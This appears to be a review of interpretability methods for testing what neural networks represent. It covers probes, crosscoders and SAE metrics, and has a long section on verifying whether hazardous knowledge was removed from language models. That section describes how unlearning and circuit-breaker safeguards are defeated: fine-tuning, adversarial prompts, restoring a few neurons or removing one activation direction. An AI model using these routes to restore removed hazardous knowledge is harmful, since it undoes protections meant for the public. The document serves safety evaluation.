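A more thorough behavioural test uses histories chosen to cause errors instead of random ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does this for chess, using an adversary that plays only legal moves and tries to make the model play an illegal one. This should find rare failures sooner than random sampling, but it doesn't identify their cause. Linear probes for the board may not identify it either, because the probes had only a limited causal connection with the models' predictions.

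### Does a network that predicts orbits have Newton's law?

A model may represent something for one task and not draw on it for another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this with an *inductive-bias probe*. Unlike the probes in the last section, it doesn't read activations. It fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains the model further on a small new task, and examines how the model generalizes. For Othello, the steps are:

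1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 lists of moves, label each according to the board it leads to, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
3. Have the copy predict labels for new lists of moves.
4. Repeat the exercise 100 times with fresh labels.

If the model generalizes from the board, a copy should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board. It should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Writing $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label that a copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$ gives to input $x$, and $\phi(x)$ for the true state, the two scores are

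$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

The reported scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The method has an advantage over ordinary probes because it depends only on which inputs share a state, so describing discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" doesn't change the result.

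A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game gave no advantage on these new tasks. But Othello-GPT, which also learned from lists of moves, uses an internal representation of the board to choose its moves. If the two trained networks work similarly, a poor score on these tasks doesn't mean that the network doesn't represent the board.

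Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group together boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The taxi network groups intersections similarly. For 91% of intersections, the direction was more similar to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to any other group's average. Since that network could also tell individual intersections apart, grouping by legal moves doesn't imply that finer distinctions are absent.

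The same study applied the method to planets. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next, and on new systems it explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position. They then tested whether it had acquired Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a star and a planet as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

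where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to predict this force, using the true values at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

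The network may have represented force despite this failure to transfer. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the force experiment but also read the network's activations before fine-tuning. A linear probe on these activations predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 on 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After they fine-tuned the whole network, its force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force. Speed and distance also became harder to read from the neurons that changed most.

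They attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data. Every star in that data had the same mass, so the network could do well on it while losing quantities that matter in other systems. This explains the solar-system result well, but it applies less well to the larger experiment, where the star masses varied and the formulas were still wrong.

Fine-tuning can damage representations in other fields too. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model of electrical brain recordings did worse than a probe on the frozen model in 28 of 109 conditions.

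Fine-tuning can hide the fact that a network lacks a concept. Internò and colleagues tried to read internal energy from networks that had failed to learn a supernova simulation. A linear probe on the frozen activations reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning reached 0.71, apparently by teaching the network the new task.

Even a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the orbit network calculates forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained their own transformers on orbits and found that what these represented depended on how much history they could see. The figures below are $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear readout explains:

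| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the elliptical orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network with a long history seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Its long-range predictions were also more accurate. Because an ellipse contains much of the information needed to calculate the force, a probe can partly recover the force from a network that doesn't use it. The original orbit network, which also had a long history, may work this way. If so, it lacks Newton's law but has another good description of the motion.

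Liu and colleagues also found a more basic weakness in the original network. It divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and must learn a separate vector for each one. A linear readout of those vectors explained only about 86% of the variance in position. Later layers might correct this, but a network that represents position imprecisely will have trouble calculating distances.

A poor result on an inductive-bias probe therefore has at least three possible causes: the model never represented the structure, it didn't use the structure for the new task, or fine-tuning destroyed it. Examining the frozen network before fine-tuning helps to rule out the last of these.

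### Which concepts do image generators leave out?

World-model tests need someone to specify the true states in advance. There is no list of true states for photographs, but researchers can compare what a generator produces with the data it should imitate. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for PixArt, Kandinsky and two versions of Stable Diffusion.

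They took 10,000 captioned images from a large web collection and had each generator make a new image from each caption. They passed the real and generated images through DINOv2, a separate image network, and then through an SAE that divides DINOv2's activations into 32,000 latents. Their score for latent $k$ is

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\bar z_k^{\,\text{generated}} - \bar z_k^{\,\text{real}}\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

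where $\bar z_k$ is the latent's average strength over a set of images. A score of 0.5 means that it is equally strong in both sets. The researchers call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents. Exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. In all four generators, the distribution of scores had a longer tail on the suppressed side. Some gaps were specific to one model, such as a pan that was missing from Kandinsky's output but appeared in that of the other three. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated at 0.82, while those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

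Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger mismatches, which suggests that many of the gaps come from too few training examples. But the score may overlook some rare concepts. A latent scores below 0.1 only if its average strength is at least $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, lower in the generated images than in the real ones. Strengths can't be negative, so under the formula as written, a latent that averages less than 2.2 in the real images can't count as suppressed, even if it never appears in the generated ones.

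The main weakness is that the comparison covers only concepts in its own dictionary. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss anything DINOv2 or the SAE represents poorly. If a dictionary had a latent for hands but none that depended on the number of fingers, a generator that draws six-fingered hands would look normal in the comparison. A bird feeder counts as missing only because the dictionary has a latent for it. A later section explains why dictionaries leave out many concepts.

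A generator's failure to draw something is also weak evidence that it lacks the concept. It might represent a pan when it processes the caption and then fail to draw it. A good match does not guarantee understanding either, because some of the closest matches between real and generated images were copies of patterns the generator had memorized. Image comparison is most useful for making a shortlist of concepts that researchers can then look for in the generator's activations.

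### Does one network have a concept that another lacks?

Comparing two networks can suggest concepts that one has and the other lacks. The usual pair is a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a chat model made by fine-tuning it for conversation. A *crosscoder* is an SAE that handles both at once. It reads the activations of both models and calculates one set of latent strengths $f_j(x)$, but it gives every latent two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

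$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero length. Researchers can therefore sort latents by the relative lengths of their two directions:

$$\Delta(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

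A value near 1 marks a latent as chat-only, and a value near 0.5 marks it as shared. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of the chat-only latents, which seem to represent concepts the base model lacks, are artefacts of the sparsity penalty. For each latent, this penalty is proportional to $f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$.

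The first problem is shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and that the penalty has a weight of 2. If $s_c$ and $s_b$ are the rebuilt strengths, training minimizes

$$(3 - s_c)^2 + (1 - s_b)^2 + 2(s_c + s_b)$$

The minimum is at $s_c = 2$ and $s_b = 0$. The concept is a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but the crosscoder gives it a base direction of zero length and $\Delta$ equals 1.

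The second problem is that the penalty is the same whether the crosscoder uses one shared latent or two exclusive ones. A shared latent adds a penalty of $f\,(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together add $f\,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + f\,\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$, which is equal. The crosscoder can therefore split a concept that both models share into two latents, each of which looks exclusive to one model.

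To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat-only latent was present in the base model's activations. They calculated the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's chat direction that best fits those activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests a real difference, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have the concept. They also repeated the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations, where a split concept shows up, and on its reconstruction error, where a shrunken one does.

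They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which had one or both problems. A crosscoder with a BatchTopK rule, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, largely avoided them. This rule doesn't directly penalise the length of a direction, and splitting a concept uses two of the allowed latents instead of one. The more reliable chat-only latents included some for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

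Even these don't prove that the base model lacks the concept. The ratio measures only how much of the chat model's direction appears in the base model, so it could be zero if the base model stored the same concept along an unrelated direction. A crosscoder should often detect this, because it can learn a different direction for each model. Training a probe on the base model to predict when the chat-only latent is active, with the precautions from the last section, would be a more direct check. All of this applies only to the layer the crosscoder reads, layer 13 in this study.

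### Does the network divide things up as people do?

Researchers can also compare a network with people. In an odd-one-out test, people look at three pictures and choose the one that belongs least with the others. The researcher runs the same pictures through a network, finds the two with the closest activations and counts the third as the network's choice. When people and the network consistently disagree, they may be using different concepts. The test can therefore expose a missing concept even if nobody has named it in advance.

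Disagreement between a network and people doesn't by itself show that the network lacks a concept. Suppose a network describes objects with two numbers, one for colour and one for whether the object is a fruit. A lemon is at $(10, 1)$, a tennis ball at $(10, 0)$ and an orange at $(6, 1)$. The lemon is 1 unit from the ball and 4 from the orange, so the network's odd one out is the orange. People might choose the ball. If we multiply the second number by 10, the lemon is 10 units from the ball and still 4 from the orange, so the network's odd one out becomes the ball.

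The network already had the concept "fruit", but the concept contributed little to the distances. Researchers should therefore check whether reweighting the activations brings the network's choices into line with people's on new pictures. If it does, the concept was probably present; otherwise, the result is open to the same doubts as a failed linear probe. People's choices also depend on what they notice, so researchers can learn little from the comparison about concepts that seldom affect people's judgements of similarity.

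### Can a network signal its own ignorance?

Some networks contain features that indicate missing knowledge. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to find directions in language models that separate entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't. For example, one direction might be active for the name of an unfamiliar athlete or film.

The researchers found these directions with SAEs trained on a base model, but changing them altered whether the chat model refused to answer. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. This is another reason for caution about chat-only latents, since a behaviour can be new in the chat model even if it relies on features from the base model. Changing the directions also disrupted later parts of the network that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of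 the text, where the model produces its answer.

Auditors could use an "unknown entity" feature to find missing facts without writing a question about each one. They could run a long list of names through the model and record which ones activate the feature. They would still need to check the feature against the model's answers, because it is the network's own estimate and may be wrong.

It is less useful for finding absent concepts. To mark a name as unfamiliar, the network must already represent it as the name of something, such as an athlete or a film. If a network has no concept of some property, it may process inputs with that property as ordinary, without any feature indicating that something is missing.

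## How can one check that knowledge has been removed from a network?

A developer may want to release a model that contains no useful knowledge about building weapons, or to delete someone's private details from a model, and then has to show that the knowledge is gone. In one way this is easier than looking for unknown gaps, because the developer knows what should be missing and can often compare the model before and after the removal. But a model that has learned not to output some information can look just like one that doesn't contain it.

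### Erasing a concept from the activations

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives a formula for editing activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen label from them better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

If all the classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor can beat a constant under a convex loss, such as squared error or the usual log loss. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's mean, so equal means give every class the same average output. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average output. A constant predictor that always gives that output therefore does at least as well. The proof also shows that if the means differ, some linear predictor has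 a lower log loss than any constant.

Suppose a network's activations contain two numbers and there are four equally common inputs:

| Input | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | $(2, 3)$ and $(2, -3)$ | $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ |
| Harmless | $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ | $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ |

Before erasure, the class means are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the first number separates the classes perfectly. LEACE replaces the first number with its overall average, 1, so both means become $(1, 0)$. If we label hazardous inputs 1 and harmless ones 0, a linear predictor $0.5 + b\,x_2$ has an average squared error of $0.25 + 5b^2$. The error is lowest when $b = 0$, where the predictor guesses 0.5 for every input.

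A nonlinear classifier can still separate the classes by squaring the second number, which gives 9 for hazardous inputs and 1 for harmless ones. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they might separate the classes in a similar way.

The guarantee also covers only the loss, not accuracy. A linear rule that flags inputs whose second number is above 2 gets three of the four right, while a constant guess gets two. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that even when the group means are equal, a linear score may still tend to rank one group above the other.

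Real activations have correlated entries, so the full formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, this removes at most one direction.

The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model. After the edit, logistic regression could predict a person's gender only at chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, the gap grew to 0.158. One likely reason is that women and men can have the same mean activations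 overall but different means within a profession.

Erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so the researchers also applied LEACE to each layer in turn, starting from the first. When they erased parts of speech from LLaMA 7B this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions had no visible effect, so the model was using the grammatical information.

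LEACE works well for testing whether a network uses a concept, but it is poorly suited to removing hazardous knowledge, which consists of thousands of facts with no single label. The edit also leaves the weights that computed the concept in place. The researchers conjecture that, in general, nobody can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without damaging the rest of the activation.

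### What unlearning benchmarks measure

Developers who want to remove facts from a network usually change its weights. *Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model lose the knowledge in a "forget set" while keeping its other abilities. One simple method, gradient ascent, makes the model less likely to produce the text in the forget set. Other methods disrupt the model's activations when it reads hazardous text.

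A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, but a model could score much higher without the knowledge being tested. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions.

A low score can also mislead, because a model may have learned only to fail at one type of question. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested unlearned models with a wider range of questions, including indirect and reversed ones, and every method looked worse than it had on the older test. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), adversarial prompts recovered the targeted information from models treated with four unlearning methods at average rates of 72.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for the original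 model. By this measure, the methods had removed little.

Automatic scoring is another source of error. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the term "spurious unlearning" for cases where the metrics indicate success but the model's answers rephrase the sensitive information.

For private data, researchers often use *membership inference*, which tests whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. This differs from testing recall, because a model that cannot recite someone's address may still respond to the record in a way that reveals it was used in training.

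### Looking inside the model and retraining it

Tests of a network's internals often find knowledge that its outputs no longer show. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reviews several examples. Some researchers trained probes on the activations, while others translated the middle layers into words and could still read the supposedly erased answers. One group found that unlearning had changed how strongly the final layers used certain stored vectors, but not the vectors themselves. According to the paper, none of these tests gives a standard score for comparing results across forget sets.

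A successful probe doesn't prove that unlearning failed, even if the probe didn't learn the task by itself. Suppose a developer makes an image classifier forget zebras, and a probe can still identify zebras from its activations. The probe might also work on a network that was never trained on zebras, because that network could have learned about stripes and hooves from other pictures. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. The comparison is sound, but it requires a full retraining, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to use unlearning.

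A less demanding test is to retrain the unlearned model briefly and see whether the knowledge returns. However, the retraining itself may teach the model the answers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger that avoids this problem. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other facts that couldn't be inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the models must have kept most of the tested facts.

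Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject is an even stricter version of the test. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, training on mathematics problems raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods. For one of these, accuracy on a general knowledge test also rose, so the model may just have become better at answering questions. On closer reading, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, and the rest had contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. Retraining tests can therefore overstate how much knowledge was left, so researchers need to read the answers as well as measure accuracy.

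### What the neurons show

Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked for the mechanism behind these failures. In November 2026 they took public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

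Part of the evidence comes from how Shone and Dunlap changed the scoring of the test. Normally the model chooses a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% this way. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probability the model gave to the text of each answer. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

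The neurons suggested two ways in which the knowledge stays hidden:

- In some models, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked like this.
- In others, the model seems to compute the answer and then suppress it near the output. Neurons that are active on all text became 3 to 50 times stronger, and with one method, hundreds of times stronger.

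Shone and Dunlap then reversed some of the changes. In several models, returning a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some suppressed answers back in first place. For two other methods, they removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations. This raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

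Knowledge put back by restoring neurons from the original model is unlikely to explain much of the result, because facts are spread widely. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get one fact wrong usually means changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273. If a few dozen neurons bring back several answers at once, they probably act as a shared switch. Restored knowledge is an even less likely explanation for the second experiment, which only removed something.

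An earlier analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found the same kind of mechanism in RMU, an unlearning method from 2024. It reports that RMU works mostly by flooding the activations with "junk" in hazardous contexts. Clearing the junk restored much of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. The rest may have been removed from the network, or the repair may have been too crude to recover it.

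The results for the nine models that didn't pass the answer-ranking test are ambiguous for a similar reason. A trigger that disrupts the computation early enough would spoil the rankings as well as the choice of letter.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

The other approach is to keep the model from ever learning the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full data and the others on data from which they had first removed documents related to biological threats.

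The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

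The filtered models scored at about chance when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers without showing the models the options together. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The near-chance scores also help interpret the neuron study, which used a similar scoring method. They suggest that models without the relevant knowledge can't easily get high scores through shortcuts, although the two studies used different models and subjects.

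The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to retraining when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The approach has several limits:

- The filtered models could answer questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts but had enough general biology to understand them, so absent knowledge doesn't imply absent concepts.
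- *Circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, blocked this use of passages. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.
- Attacks on the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores without options, perhaps because the models learned better shortcuts for multiple choice.
- The models were small, and the researchers stopped training when they reached about 50% on the public biology test. A much larger model might infer missing facts from what remains, or learn more from documents that the filter missed.

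Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model.

### Which tests separate suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge?

The useful tests are those on which a model that hides a fact and a model that never learned it should behave differently.

| Test | If the knowledge is suppressed | If it is absent | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
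| Ordinary benchmark | Low score | Low score | Shortcuts can raise the score |
| Reworded questions or answer probabilities | Knowledge often returns | Score stays near chance | A trigger may disrupt these too |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Knowledge may return | Little change | The model may get better at tests in general |
| Fine-tuning on some facts, testing on others | The other facts often return | They stay missing | Some facts may imply others |
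| Speed of relearning, compared with a model that never had the knowledge | Faster | About the same | The two models must be otherwise alike |

O'Brien and colleagues ran the third test on both kinds of model, which had looked similar on the ordinary benchmark. They fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text with no focus on biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions didn't change.

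Recovering a fact that the retraining data neither contained nor implied is strong evidence that the model had kept it. Failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it is gone, because another method might succeed. The last test in the table is the best available check on that possibility. If an unlearned model needs as much data to relearn the subject as a matched model that never saw it, little usable knowledge can be left. Researchers can make this comparison at small scale with the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, by unlearning the subject from the unfiltered model and using a filtered one as the reference. Developers of much larger models rarely have such a reference, so their claims of removal usually rest on failed attempts at recovery.

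## How much of a network's activity do current methods leave unexplained?

The tests described so far check for particular concepts or facts. Researchers can also measure how much of a network's activity a dictionary leaves out in total, but the result depends heavily on the measure. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. The dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's ability to predict text by one common score, but by another it made GPT-4 perform like a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

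### Unexplained variance

The simplest measure is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which compares the reconstruction error with the variation in the activations themselves:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, and both averages are over many inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a dictionary that always outputs the mean scores 1. Many papers report the explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

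A dictionary can have a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and still miss a feature that affects the output. Suppose an activation has strengths of 3, 1 and 0.5 along three features at right angles, and the dictionary contains only the first two. The squared error is 0.25 and the squared length of the activation is 10.25, so the dictionary misses about 2.4% of the squared length. If a later layer multiplies the third feature by 10 and leaves the other two unchanged, the third contributes 5 there, more than the other two combined, and omitting it changes the output.

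Rare features have even less effect on the FVU. A feature with strength 3 on one token in 10,000 adds about 0.0009 to the variance. If the total variance is 10, leaving the feature out raises the FVU by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

A low FVU is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything the network learned. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), SAEs explained 80–90% of the variance in nearly every component they covered. They explained about the same share in an untrained copy of the small language model Pythia-70m. An untrained network's activations still depend on the words in the text, and an SAE can probably use those regularities.

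### How much worse does the network predict?

A more direct test is to replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, let the network finish its computation, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. The usual measure is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the correct token. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 2.5 to 8.2%.

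Papers often convert the result into *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. In the *residual stream*, the main pathway of a language model, this erases everything the network has computed up to that layer. The resulting loss is so high that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

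Suppose a network's loss is 2.0 with its original activations, 2.5 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them, and 12 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss. But a loss of 12 is worse than the loss from guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, which is about 10.8. If the baseline were a small language model with a loss of 3.0, the same SAE would score 50%. Gao and colleagues criticized the zero baseline for this reason, but papers still use it, including *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

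"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" favors measuring how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss as the model with the autoencoder inserted. For GPT-4, this is 10% of the original pretraining compute. The 98.2% figure for GPT-4 uses the zero baseline instead.

The two figures can describe the same increase in loss because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.3, an SAE that raises it by 0.3 cancels the benefit of 90% of the compute. On the scale from 2.0 to 12, the same increase reduces the loss recovered by only 3 percentage points.

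The compute figure is the better guide to how much is missing, but it's rough. It depends on a curve relating loss to compute, which is hard to estimate, especially for outsiders. It also doesn't show which abilities are lost. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may still correctly answer questions that no model trained with a tenth of the compute could, and fail at things that such a model could do. The figure also doesn't rule out that the dictionary is useful for a particular task.

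Gao and colleagues' result may also understate the difficulty of explaining a whole network, because they replaced the activations at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through. Explaining a computation from start to finish requires dictionaries at many layers, and their errors can add up.

### Would a larger dictionary close the gap?

Gao and colleagues also measured how the error changes with the number of latents in the dictionary, $n$, and the number active on each token, $k$. For GPT-4, they fitted this formula, which applies only when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions:

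$$\text{FVU}(n, k) \approx e^{-0.50}\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-0.017 - 0.042 \ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain $n$, so it sets a floor that a larger dictionary can't get below. Putting numbers into the formula gives the following values for the unexplained variance:

| Active latents | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million latents | Floor |
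|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

By this estimate, making the dictionary 128 times larger removes less than a third of the error. Larger networks also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

Gao and colleagues were not sure there would be a floor. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress, or some other kind of structure. Engels and colleagues see the floor as a concern for anyone hoping to explain a network completely, because it implies that larger SAEs of the same kind may never capture some part of the activations.

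However, the floor set by the constant term can't be a strict limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time, by having a separate latent for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, since it would only list the activations. The constant term is better understood as a sign of diminishing returns over the range of sizes they could study.

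### Why recent scores are hard to compare

Some newer dictionaries have much lower errors, but low errors are easy to get with more active latents or narrower data. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a set of SAEs for a small Google model, includes one that explains 97% of the variance at layer 8. It uses an average of 1,151 active latents, which is hardly sparse, since the activations have only 1,536 dimensions and can be described exactly with that many numbers.

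*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explain more than 99.6% of the variance with 220 to 288 active latents. The SAEs were trained on only 2,000 spatial reasoning examples per language. For Qwen2.5-7B, each SAE has 114,688 latents and was trained on 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, or roughly one latent for every three or four tokens. A high score here doesn't show that the SAE would explain the same network on ordinary text.

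Larger open collections use broad data and stricter limits on active latents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2*. They trained dictionaries of up to about a million latents and aimed for 10 to 150 active latents per token. They also fine-tuned a few of the SAEs on a loss that penalizes both reconstruction error and changes in the model's predictions, which encourages the dictionary to keep weak features that later layers depend on.

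### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

If the part that an SAE leaves out were mostly noise, losing it should do little harm. In 2024 a result seemed to show the opposite. Gurnee, in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions. For comparison, he replaced them with random points at the same distance from the original activation. He measured the change in predictions with the *KL divergence*,

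$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are the probabilities of token $w$ before and after the replacement. Unlike the loss, this also registers changes in the probabilities of incorrect tokens.

The SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points. Changing only the length of the activation to match the reconstruction had almost no effect, so shrinkage wasn't the cause. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation, so it didn't depend on errors building up over several tokens. For individual tokens, many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as a random point did, and many others changed them far more.

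One of Gurnee's explanations was that random points make a poor comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, but the network uses only 500 of them. A random error spreads over all 1,000, so half of its squared length falls in dimensions the network ignores. An SAE error probably lies mostly in the 500 that the network uses. For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared length in those 500 dimensions, so an SAE error would raise it about twice as much as a random error of the same length, even if the SAE error were not unusual in any other way.

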